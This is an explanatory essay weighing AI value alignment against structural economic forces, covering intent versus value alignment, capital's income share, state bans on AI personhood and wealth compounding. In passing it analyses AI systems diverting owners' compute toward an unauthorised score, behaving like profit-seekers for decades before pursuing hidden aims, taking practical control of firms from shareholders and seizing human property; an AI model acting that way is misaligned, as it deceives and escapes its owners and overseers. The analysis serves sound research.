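# Does AI value alignment matter more if AI systems gain economic power, and how to weigh it against structural economic forces

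## The question, the two positions and the terms they use

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue aims that people would approve of. Software already places orders and picks investments for its owners, and more capable systems could come to control a large part of the world's wealth. Some people conclude that the objectives developers train into these systems will then determine how that wealth is used. Others expect competition, prices and law to make every system behave in much the same way, whatever objectives it started with.

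The disagreement would matter in practice to a foundation weighing two proposals for how to spend $100 million. The alignment proposal would pay for better values in AI systems, through research into how a system should behave when its instructions don't cover a situation, methods for training it to behave that way, and tests of whether it still does in situations its developers didn't prepare it for. The institutions proposal would pay for better laws and markets around the systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives one example, an intermediary that bargains with an AI assistant company on behalf of thousands of users and pays the company according to how much those users benefit.

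Each proposal has advocates who think theirs comes first. *AI character is a big deal*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, ranks work on the character of AI systems among the most valuable things anyone can do today. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people must first align the economic system with human values, because developers who build AI in an economy bent on endless growth would be training it to pursue growth. The foundation needs to know how far each proposal would change the outcome, not who is right in general. Values could well matter a great deal while the next dollar still does more good elsewhere.

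### The case for values and the case for structure

One position is that AI systems' values matter more as the systems gain economic power, because wealth is a claim on labour, materials and energy, and whoever controls it decides how they are used. Economies produce food, houses and concerts because human buyers want them. If AI systems take over much of the buying and investing, production will follow their objectives instead.

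Forethought also argues that AI systems will take part in almost all of the most important decisions, as advisers if not as deciders, and that some individual decisions depend on the character of whoever makes them. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert of American missiles, judged it false and did not pass it on, although protocol required him to. Developers currently have wide latitude over the character of AI systems. Forethought compares them to people in charge of hiring the entire future workforce, with a far wider range of personalities to choose from than humans offer.

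For the structural position in its boldest form, there are Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley: people can put up barriers, but physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly where the water ends up. Their evidence is convergence. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigation, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies. (The three write for a company that works on automation, and the essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have a stake in the conclusion.)

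This is decent evidence about which tools people invent, but much weaker evidence about what they do with the wealth those tools create. The essay itself notes that the Aztecs and the Spanish worshipped different gods. Their similar means served different ends, and a dispute about the objectives of AI systems is about ends.

The structural position therefore also relies on an argument about competition. An AI system that spends money on its own objectives has less to reinvest. It may lose customers to a cheaper rival and be replaced, or its owner may notice and retrain it. Forethought raises a version of this argument against its own view. The objection is that commercial and military pressure limits the range of characters that companies can viably give their systems, and that users who dislike a system's scruples can ignore them, split a task into innocent-looking pieces, or remove the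 scruples by fine-tuning.

Forethought grants that these pressures narrow the choice considerably, but argues that they leave gaps, especially in rare events. Constitutional crises, for example, happen too infrequently for the market to shape how an AI system behaves in one, yet that behaviour could matter enormously. The two positions therefore disagree mostly about how much difference value alignment can still make.

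### Two fund managers

People use "alignment" to mean two different things, and the dispute is hard to follow unless the two meanings are kept separate. Suppose a retired teacher hands her savings to an AI fund manager.

An obedient manager has no aims except hers. It looks for a steady income at low risk if she asks for one, and buys tobacco shares if she asks for those. This is intent alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns motives, not competence, so a manager that buys bonds because it wrongly believes she prefers them is mistaken but still aligned. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. The same caution applies to a system's "objectives", which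 is shorthand for the outcomes that its behaviour steers towards.

Now give the teacher a manager with aims of its own. It does want her portfolio to do well, but it also wants to climb a league table that means nothing to her. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled an agent of this kind inside a firm. The agent controls computing capacity A and diverts an amount b of it to a task that the owner never authorised. The owner knows about the agent's tastes but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent picks b to maximise

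m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π(A − b) is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is a score that the agent values and the owner does not, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The factor m is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a shared disaster that becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more.

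In this model, prices limit how much capacity the agent diverts. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work adds more to profit, so diverting another unit means giving up more profit. A likelier disaster has the opposite effect. It would reduce profit but not the score, so the score becomes relatively more attractive to the agent. Depending on the numbers, the economy may have one equilibrium or several, with diversion low in some and high in others. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible numbers, and their central guesses gave a single equilibrium with relatively low diversion. Such guesses are weak evidence about a real economy. The model's structure is more useful, because in the basic version market forces change how far the agent acts on its aims but not the aims themselves.

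The other sense of alignment is value alignment, which means that a system's own objectives are good by some stated human standard. A manager that quietly moved the teacher's savings into malaria vaccines would be value-aligned by many standards but not intent-aligned, since she asked for an income. A manager that obeyed a warlord would be intent-aligned, though many standards would count its objectives as bad. Someone has to state the standard, and Forethought separates "moral alignment", which follows a particular conception of ethics, from "compromise alignment", which aims for behaviour that a broad coalition of powerful actors could accept.

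Intent alignment also leaves open who counts as the operator. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) examines the usual arrangement, in which a human manager stands between the client and the AI system. The manager owes the client loyalty and also writes the system's objective. A system could serve the firm's intentions perfectly and still shortchange the client.

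The obedient manager is the simpler case for the question of wealth, because the teacher's values determine how her money is used, just as they would with a human broker. The machine's own values begin to matter when it has aims she did not give it, or when her instructions leave it a choice, as instructions often do.

### Power, forces, selection and flexible influence

Economic power here means the ability to decide how wealth is saved, invested and spent, with or without legally owning it. For example, a teacher whose savings are run by a manager still owns them, but the manager decides where they go. AI systems could gain a great deal of this power without any change in property law.

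Structural economic forces are pressures from competition, prices, technology and law that push actors with different values towards the same conduct. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives an example. An AI assistant could free a doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Market incentives determine which of these happens. The assistant is the same in both cases, and giving it better values would probably change little, because it has no say in staffing.

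Structural economic forces change what actors do through incentives, such as wages in Pinter's model. They also change the mix of actors through selection, because types that grow faster become a larger share of the whole even if no individual changes its behavior. For instance, savers' wealth grows faster than spenders' wealth. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pressed this point with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell in June 2026.

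*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a case in which selection can favour aligned AI systems even if they copy themselves more slowly in normal times. In this case, people restore aligned systems first after a large failure, so alignment works as insurance. The advantage lasts only while the systems depend on people to restore them.

The last term is flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose holder can decide later how to use them. Money and computing capacity are good examples, and a half-built railway is a poor one. The idea matters because an AI system with unusual objectives could get around competition by behaving exactly like a pure profit-seeker for decades, accumulating money, and pursuing its objectives afterwards. Competition would then determine how the system earns money but have little effect on what it eventually buys. A related claim,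 called strategy-stealing, is that a group with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining influence and do as well for its size. Both ideas assume that the values survive the wait and that protecting them in the meantime takes few resources.

### One dominant system or many

How much structural forces can shape the outcome depends on how many independent AI systems there are. In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge called the case with one dominant system AI monotheism and the case with many systems AI polytheism. Under monotheism, one system improves itself until it is far ahead of all others and takes control of everything. No rival can undercut it, and no court can enforce a judgment against it. Its values determine what happens, so alignment is close to being the only thing that matters. Institutions could affect the outcome only beforehand, by influencing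 who builds the system or by stopping anyone from building it.

Polytheism means a scenario in which a great many AI systems, perhaps trillions, compete economically or militarily. Structural forces can operate in this scenario, and the two positions directly conflict over it. The fear, which Millidge takes from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", is that AI systems will copy themselves until resources barely cover survival. Any system that devotes resources to something it values would then lose to one that does not, until only maximisers of growth and power remain. Millidge doubts that competition is so destructive. Plankton compete ferociously and have stayed enormously diverse, and he argues that human kindness and fairness evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight. But he says this depends on conditions that include roughly equal power, repeated dealings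 and a memory for who cheated, and he is unsure that AI systems would meet them.

The number of AI systems can be misleading, though. Forethought expects only a handful of leading AI companies, which may copy one another, and there might be just one at the crucial time. A trillion copies of one model, all with the same values, would be many competitors in the market but close to a single actor in their goals, so selection among them would have little variety to work on.

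### What a reader has to estimate

Five quantities put the dispute in terms a funder can use. The directed share (W) is the share of long-run resources that AI systems direct. W alone can't settle much, because a system that tracks a stock index might direct a trillion dollars and choose nothing, since its mandate fixes every purchase. Discretion (D) is the part of those resources that the systems can use as they choose, within the limits set by owners, law and rivals. Much of the structural position amounts to the claim that D is small, and tighter law can make it smaller.

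Persistence (K) is the chance that the systems in charge later still hold the values that developers train in today. Developers replace models often, and one generation helps to build the next, so values can drift or a new owner can overwrite them. K would be high if the world reached lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. These three quantities multiply: if AI systems direct half of all resources, choose freely over a fifth of that, and have an even chance of keeping today's values, those values decide an expected 5% of the total. (The numbers are invented.)

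The fourth quantity is how good the trained values are, measured by how well resources would serve the stated standard if those values decided their use. The alignment proposal is meant to raise it. The fifth is how good the outcome is when those values do not decide it, and the institutions proposal is mainly meant to raise that. The fifth is close to zero on Alexander's picture of competition but could be respectable on Millidge's. The value of alignment depends on the gap between the fourth and the fifth. If markets and law would produce something nearly as good regardless of the systems' values, better training adds little even when W, D and K are all high. If they would produce something close to worthless, the 5% could be most of the total value.

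## Estimating how much wealth AI systems would direct

AI systems could gain economic power by owning property, managing property for people, or running firms that their owners no longer direct. The directed share W includes the wealth in all three cases, but the systems would have very different amounts of discretion in each.

### Owning, managing and running firms

Suppose an AI system owned a shipping company outright. No client would expect an income from it and no shareholder could dismiss it, so how it used the profits would depend on its own objectives. It would have wide discretion, though taxes, safety rules and cheaper rivals would still constrain it.

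When an AI system manages someone's property, such as the retired teacher's savings, the owner's values determine how it is managed, except where her instructions leave the system a choice. She can read the statements, change the instructions or move her money elsewhere. But thousands of portfolios would fit a request for "a steady income at low risk", and the system has to pick one. Each choice is minor, but the same preference for certain investments across millions of accounts could move a lot of money.

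A firm run by AI systems is harder to classify. Its shareholders are people with the legal right to replace the management. But if no human understands the firm's decisions well enough to question them, the shareholders can check little except whether they are paid a dividend. The systems then choose the products, suppliers and research projects, and their values can influence any choice that doesn't threaten the dividend.

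### Why capital's share of income could approach one

How large W can become depends partly on capital's share of the world's income. Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair or a data centre. Wages go to people, who mostly decide for themselves how to spend them. Robots and AI systems count as capital, so if they did all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, and whoever managed that capital would direct most of the economy.

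In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. Capital has historically received between 20 and 40 percent of income in developed countries, and they think labour kept its share in that range. As capital accumulates, each extra unit earns less, because a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. Workers also become scarcer relative to machines, so their wages rise.

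Economists call capital and labour gross complements if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. The dividing line is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when relative prices change. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. In the textbook model with a constant σ,

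capital income ÷ labour income = c × x^((σ − 1)/σ)

where x is capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose capital starts with 30% of income and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. With σ at 0.5, capital's share falls below 1%. With σ at 2, it rises to about 81%, and another hundredfold increase takes it to about 98%. The actual share did neither, and the usual explanation is that σ was below 1 while new technology kept making each worker more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers.

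Trammell and Patel have a fair amount of evidence that σ has been low. They cite Knoblach and colleagues, who reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. Finally, frontier economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries, whereas better technology should have kept speeding up growth if machines could already have multiplied without workers.

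Piketty's main evidence against capital and labor being complements comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarcer relative to output and its share of income fell. If they were complements, capital's share should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern may reverse after excluding housing and properly accounting for depreciation.

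None of this evidence can show what happens after full automation, so Trammell and Patel rely on a conditional argument. If robots and computers can do every job, including building and repairing more robots, an extra robot no longer needs an extra worker to be useful. Robots therefore stay useful as they multiply, and capital's share approaches one.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution could raise capital's share of income but argues that a rising share need not reach 100%. Labour's share goes to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, with no task left at which people have a comparative advantage, or if capital outgrows labour forever. For capital to do that, its return must stay above what savers demand, however much capital already exists. Albrecht therefore separates three scenarios, in which capital's share stays around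 30 to 40%, climbs to perhaps 50, 60 or 70% and settles there, or approaches 100%. He objects that Trammell and Patel go straight to the third.

His other objection is that the rapid progress that makes machines better substitutes for workers also makes them more expensive to own, because they become obsolete sooner. As an illustration, if savers want 4% a year after losses, a machine that loses 6% of its value each year must earn 10%. If next year's model cuts the machine's value by 40%, it must earn 44%, and investors will stop adding machines much sooner. Trammell and Patel also expect faster depreciation, but they use it to explain why capital would escape taxes more easily.

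Albrecht seems right that an intermediate outcome is possible and could last a long time. But this matters less for W than for wages, because raising the capital share from 70% to 100% increases the capital income to be directed by less than half. Who directs that income could matter far more, and a high capital share doesn't determine who does, since people own all the robots in Trammell and Patel's scenario.

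### What the law allows in late 2026

No legal system appears to let an AI system own property in its own name, and several American states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho barred AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, Fox News reports. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to a summary by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

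That makes at least four states. A similar bill in Oklahoma passed the House by 94 votes to 2 but died in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

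An Ohio bill is more specific about economic power and would forbid AI systems to own property or hold a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, which Strohacker (2025) wrote for the state legislature. The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the House technology committee. He said in November 2026 that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

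Other statutes assign the products of AI systems to people. In Arkansas, the person who prompts a generative AI tool owns its output by default, or their employer does if the prompting was part of their job, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. An AI system that designed a valuable product there would have no claim to it.

Companies and crypto wallets come closest to getting around these rules. A company can own property, and a ban on AI personhood does not stop its human directors from approving whatever an AI system recommends. Since 2021, Wyoming has registered "decentralised autonomous organisations", companies that run partly on software rules, as a type of limited liability company. The company, not the software, legally owns the property. An AI system that has the secret key to a crypto wallet can spend the coins no matter who a court would say owns them. But the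 system could not sue to recover stolen coins, and people could still shut down the computers it runs on.

Personhood bans therefore stop AI systems from legally owning wealth, but barely affect AI systems that manage wealth for others or run firms. Liability law may affect these uses more. Since January 2026, California defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). Owners who may have to pay for a system's decisions have a reason to keep monitoring them.

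There seems to be no reliable total for how much money AI agents handle today. Even a good total would help estimate only W, not D, because it would include index trackers, which don't choose their own investments.

### Whether legal owners keep control

There is a good argument that ownership of capital will matter more than ever. Talent is currently hard to buy, because the best people are hard to identify and many of them won't work for just anyone. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX started and had far more money to spend, yet SpaceX pulled well ahead. Firms could run as many copies of a brilliant AI engineer as they could pay for, so spending would produce results much more reliably. Meanwhile, most people would lose the bargaining power that comes from their work. Whoever held capital at the start would then have a lasting advantage, with AI systems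 as their employees.

The argument is strong on what money could buy, but it assumes that AI systems will obey their owners. A shareholder in an AI company can vote at the annual meeting but has no direct way to shape the model's objectives, whereas the people who train it and write its instructions do. Owning the capital therefore gives control only if the systems are intent-aligned to the owner specifically.

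Beren Millidge doubts that owners would keep their position even in a peaceful transition that left property law intact. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and ran the political system on the eve of the industrial revolution. The new factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, so aristocrats looked perfectly placed to benefit, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players.

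Millidge thinks this happened partly because the form of capital changed. Factories offered higher returns than farmland and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook people who owned estates. Landowners could in principle have invested across the whole economy, but much of the growth was in new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. Something similar may be happening now. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

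Investors also can't tell in advance which ventures will succeed, so they have to offer many of them fairly similar terms. The best ventures keep the difference between what they paid for capital and what it was worth to them. Millidge calls this value leakage and argues that it compounds. If human owners lost 1% of their share in every round of growth and never won any back, they would lose half of it after about 69 rounds. He suspects that incumbents in today's economy capture less than half of new value, in which case a few rounds would be enough.

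The comparison is limited because an industrialist in 1820 could own his factory, while an AI system today cannot own property. Value that one investor fails to capture must therefore go to another person or company, so the history is better evidence that wealth will move among people and companies than that it will pass to AI systems. For these shifts to raise AI systems' share, either the law must let them own property or the companies that collect the gains must have owners who don't actually control them.

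Millidge's remaining argument deals with that second possibility and needs no change in the law. Investors already have little control over the companies they own. Managers know far more about the business and care about one firm, while an index-fund investor owns a sliver of hundreds. In practice, he argues, ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another than their shareholders, so practical control could pass to them well before legal ownership did. This is the most convincing part of his case, because shareholders already struggle to control human managers. But he adds that companies have little direct economic incentive to build independent agents when they could build obedient ones. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from owners gradually giving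 agents more autonomy because it is cheaper not to check them.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel need but mostly leave unstated, including that humans stay the main holders of capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when machines outthink them, and that everyone respects property rights at unlimited scale. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, the best returns will go to those instructed to seek them, and these systems will end up controlling all capital. If they aren't allowed to, they will struggle to transact, and a property system that excludes the economy's most active participants may stop working. He also thinks AI systems might eventually agree to seize human property while respecting one another's.

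The claim about returns also needs an assumption about saving rates. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone with the same budget gets equally good AI investment advice. If so, a human-owned fund and an AI-owned fund of the same size would earn about the same return, since similar systems would run both. The AI-owned fund would still grow faster if people withdrew money to live on and the AI left its money invested. Zvi gives no numbers, and his conclusion depends on a legal change that at least four states have ruled out for now. But the second half of his dilemma suggests where pressure to repeal those bans might come from.

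### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below divide long-run resources by who owns and who directs them. They assume that people spend their own wages, so W comes entirely out of capital's share. Each cell gives two numbers, both based on judgement rather than measurement: first the percentage of all resources that falls in that category, then how much of it the AI systems can use as they choose.

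| Case | Managed for people | AI-run firms that owners don't steer | Owned by AI systems | W | D | W × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20%, of which 5% free | none | none | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Middle | 48%, of which 10% free | 12%, of which 60% free | none | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| High | 20%, of which 30% free | 35%, of which 70% free | 40%, of which 90% free | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |

In the low case, capital's share stays near its historical ceiling of 40%, and AI systems manage half of it. People still have useful work to do, as in Albrecht's mildest scenario. Other jurisdictions adopt liability rules like California's, so owners write narrow mandates and check the results. A system might choose between two similar bonds but would rarely decide an investment's purpose.

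In the middle case, capital's share is 75%, a little above the range Albrecht gives for his intermediate scenario. AI systems direct four fifths of it because they are cheaper and better than human managers. Bans on AI ownership hold. Most owners keep some control over their money, but a fifth of the AI-directed wealth is in firms of the kind Millidge describes, where shareholders monitor little besides the dividend. The AI systems' discretion in those firms is limited to 60% because the firms still face competitors and regulators.

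The high case requires nearly full automation and a change in the law. Capital receives nearly all income, AI systems direct 95% of it, and they own a large part outright. This is less than the total control Zvi predicts, because some people would probably keep assets and continue giving instructions. W and D rise together because the same changes increase both. A law letting AI systems own property would add to the wealth they direct, and no human owner could limit how they use it. Owners who can't follow what their firms are doing are also poorly placed to give them orders.

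The result depends most on the AI-run firms. In the middle case, they hold only a fifth of the wealth that AI systems direct but 60% of the part the systems can use freely. If shareholders regained enough control to limit those firms as much as other managed property, W would still be 60%, but the share of all resources that the systems can use freely would fall from 12% to 6%.

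## What saving and compounding do to an AI system's share of wealth

The low, middle and high cases each describe shares of wealth at a single point in time, but those shares can change. An AI system that owned 1% of everything could legally end up with most of it by reinvesting more of its income than other owners do. This is probably the best argument that AI systems' values will matter more as they get richer. It needs some arithmetic, because the result depends heavily on how long the process takes.

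### Owners who never have enough

Most people care less about extra wealth once they have plenty, which economists call satiation. In the June 2026 interview, Patel asked what would happen if some owners never reached that point. Evolution gave humans the drives that now determine what the world economy produces. He expected a similar process to favour AI systems that grow, and firms running on AI that grow. These systems and firms probably wouldn't spend much on human services. Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, agreed that he had no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI system to prefer dealing with humans.

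Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, made the argument more precise. Suppose two equally rich people satiate at the same speed, but one wants a human therapist and the other is happy with a machine. They have about the same reason to save, so neither's wealth outgrows the other's. Now suppose one person soon has enough capital and the other wants to explore the universe. If the explorer is rational, they save more and hold most of the wealth in the long run. An owner's share of wealth therefore depends much more on how quickly they satiate than on whether they want human company.

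Some owners already behave a bit like the explorer. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out his wealth as dividends but prefers that the company build more data centres. Trammell added that people can have reasons to accumulate wealth without loving money. Political and religious movements may compete for influence, and a utilitarian who wants to create as many happy beings as possible could use almost unlimited wealth.

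Imas thought the desire to accumulate wealth for its own sake was unusual. He said past industrialists mostly wanted admiration, and ended up buying things and building libraries. But he conceded that Patel's story would be right about anyone who had that desire, and he had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough.

The exceptions are easier to imagine among AI systems, which may not share the human wish for comfort or admiration. But this doesn't show that AI systems will be insatiable. A system trained to serve its users might have no use for wealth of its own. The argument holds only if at least one insatiable system can keep what it earns.

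### How fast the shares move

Suppose a fortune earns a return r each year and its owner reinvests a fraction s of that return. The fortune then grows at the rate s × r. If A and B earn the same return but save at different rates, the ratio of their fortunes after t years is

A(t) ÷ B(t) = (A(0) ÷ B(0)) × e^((s_A − s_B) × r × t)

Say an AI system starts with 1% of all wealth and saves 95% of its returns, everyone else saves 80%, and the return is 30% a year. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1, so it must grow by a factor of 99. It grows by (0.95 − 0.80) × 0.30, or 4.5% a year. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.595, and dividing that by 0.045 gives about 102 years. At a return of 5%, the ratio grows by only 0.75% a year and the AI system needs about 613 years. (These figures assume continuous compounding. With yearly compounding, they are about 129 and 640.)

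The share rises slowly at first. After 50 years at the 30% return, the AI system holds less than 9% of all wealth. Once it has half, it needs another 102 years to reach 99%.

The result is very sensitive to how much everyone else saves:

| Others save | Years to half at a 30% return | Years to half at a 5% return | Growth of the others' wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 204 | about 165-fold |
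| 80% | 102 | 613 | about 44 billion-fold |
| 90% | 306 | 1,838 | more than 10^35-fold |

The last column is the same for both returns because a higher return gets the AI system to half of all wealth sooner but doesn't change how much the economy has to grow first. In the 80% row, other people's wealth grows 44 billion-fold before the AI system catches up. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach several million times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Wealth can grow without using more energy, so this isn't a strict limit, but it is a reason to doubt that the AI system would reach half. If growth stopped after other people's wealth had risen a millionfold, the AI system would have only about 12% of all wealth.

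A modest difference in saving probably isn't enough for an AI system with a small share of wealth to end up owning most of the economy. A large difference could be enough, since people who spent half their returns would lose their majority after 165-fold growth. The outcome also depends on the starting share.

A small share also needn't mean poverty. In the example, people are far richer when the AI system overtakes them than they were at the start, but they lose the ability to decide how most resources are used.

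People could respond by saving more. If everyone saved 95% of their returns, the AI system's share of wealth would stay at 1%, but people would have to cut their spending from 20% of returns to 5%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a similar race between households that expect wealth to determine who controls future AI labour. Each household saves more to get ahead, but because they all do, none gets ahead and all consume less.

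The example assumes legal ownership, but an AI-run firm could compound in much the same way by keeping its profits instead of paying them out. In the middle case above, firms that their owners don't steer hold 12% of all resources. If those firms reinvested 95% of a 30% return and everyone else reinvested 80%, they would hold half of all resources in about 44 years. The shareholders would still legally own the firms, and might not object while their shares were rising.

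### Patience and risk

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since at least 1928, when Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* described families that live forever and discount future enjoyment at different rates. At a discount rate of about 0.7% a year, for instance, an enjoyment today counts twice as much as the same enjoyment in a hundred years. Ramsey assumed that a family needs some minimum income to live on, and that a higher but finite income gives it all the satisfaction it could have, which he called bliss.

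A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves, and its spending rises until it reaches bliss. If its discount rate is above the interest rate, it prefers to spend now and ends up with the bare minimum. Society divides into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved the sharper result that if households can't borrow against their future wages, the most patient one owns all the capital in the long run and the others live on their wages. For example, three households might have discount rates of 2%, 3% and 5%. As capital accumulates, its return falls. At a return of 4%, the third household is running down its savings while the other two add to theirs. At 2.5%, only the first is still saving. The return settles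 at 2%, and by then the other two have no capital left.

The result holds even if the gap in patience is tiny, though it may take a very long time. But under full automation, returns might stay high, in which case even fairly impatient owners could keep getting richer while their share shrank. Owners who ran out of capital would also have little or no wage income to fall back on.

An owner who saves a lot can still lose everything on a bad investment. Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly on heads with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. Betting the whole fortune every time gives the highest average wealth, because a few extremely lucky investors pull up the average, but almost everyone goes bankrupt. Betting half the fortune still gives an average gain of 10% per toss, yet the typical fortune shrinks by about 3%. The typical fortune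 grows fastest, by about 2% per toss, when the investor bets a fifth of it each time.

The Kelly rule gives that fraction. It tells an investor to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which for an even-money bet means staking a fraction of wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. They advise anyone who starts far behind to take more risk than the rule recommends, because such a person has no other hope of catching up, even though they will probably go bust.

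An AI system that maximized its expected wealth would accept all-or-nothing bets and most likely ruin itself. The systems that last would keep seeking more wealth without risking all of it, whatever they intended to use the money for.

### Why patient investors do not already own the world

If a fortune grew 1% a year faster than the rest of the economy, its size relative to the rest of the economy would multiply by about 21,000 over a thousand years. Yet Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. He gives four reasons for this, and argues that machine intelligence could reverse each of them.

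Most income now goes to workers, so someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output. Full automation would reverse this by raising capital's share of income.

Two of the other reasons are that parents have only a weak influence on their children's values, and that an owner who dies has to leave the money to managers who want somewhat different things. Christiano expects that owners, or earlier machines, will eventually be able to set a new machine's values directly. The same manager, or exact copies of it, could then run a fortune indefinitely. This assumes that someone has learned to pass values on reliably. An AI system that couldn't pass its values on to its successors would be in much the same position as the medieval family.

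The remaining reason is that governments tax or seize large fortunes. Christiano thinks machines might win political representation, since they could argue as persuasively as people and seem just as sympathetic. The state bans on AI personhood are evidence against this so far. Christiano calls the overall argument plausible but far from certain.

Christiano also has an answer to the value leakage that Millidge describes, in which investors lose part of their gains to whoever founds the best new ventures. In a machine economy, the founders are machines that investors can own, so an investor who owns 1% of everything also owns 1% of the lucky founders and recovers the lost gains.

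The answer works only for an investor who can invest across the whole economy. Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' descendants don't dominate the economy partly because nobody could do this before index funds existed. A small fraction of companies created most of the value, and a family that didn't invest in them fell behind. He worried that private AI companies are making broad investment hard again. Trammell was less worried because he thought the leading AI companies would probably go public soon.

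Even families that invested well usually suffered what Trammell called dissipation shocks, in which heirs squandered the money or a foundation gave it away. Trammell and Patel expect such shocks to become the only limit on family fortunes in an automated economy, and to be nearly impossible to recover from because there would be no wages to rebuild with. They therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. AI systems may also be easier than people to bind to a fixed policy, so an AI trustee could keep a dead person's fortune growing for centuries, and the compounding would then benefit the dead person's values.

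### Falling returns, taxes and confiscation

Imas's main objection was that returns depend on what people want. Data centres earn high returns now, but once people have all they want from capital, new ones will earn less. The rich will then have less reason to invest and will spend more.

Trammell agreed that the return depends on how one measures it. If one robot could build a hundred robots in a year, the return in robots would be about 10,000%. But the price of robots might fall so fast that an investor could buy hardly more ballet tickets than before. Someone who wants ballet would then have little reason to put off spending, while the fall in price wouldn't hurt an owner who only wants more robots.

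That weakens the objection considerably. Lower returns slow everyone's growth, but satiated owners respond by spending more while insatiable owners keep saving, so the gap between their saving rates widens. The 613-year figure for a 5% return assumes that people respond to lower returns by spending much less of their wealth. At a 30% return, someone who saves 80% of their income spends 6% of their wealth each year, while the AI system spends 1.5%. If both kept spending those percentages after the return fell to 5%, the people's wealth would shrink by 1% a year and the AI system's would grow by 3.5%. The AI system would then still hold half of all wealth in 102 years.

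Taxes are a more serious obstacle. A flat annual tax on wealth slows both fortunes equally, so the AI system still catches up in the same number of years. But a government could keep it from catching up by adding an extra annual tax on its wealth equal to the difference between the two fortunes' growth rates. In the example, the extra tax would be 4.5% a year at the 30% return and 0.75% at the 5% return.

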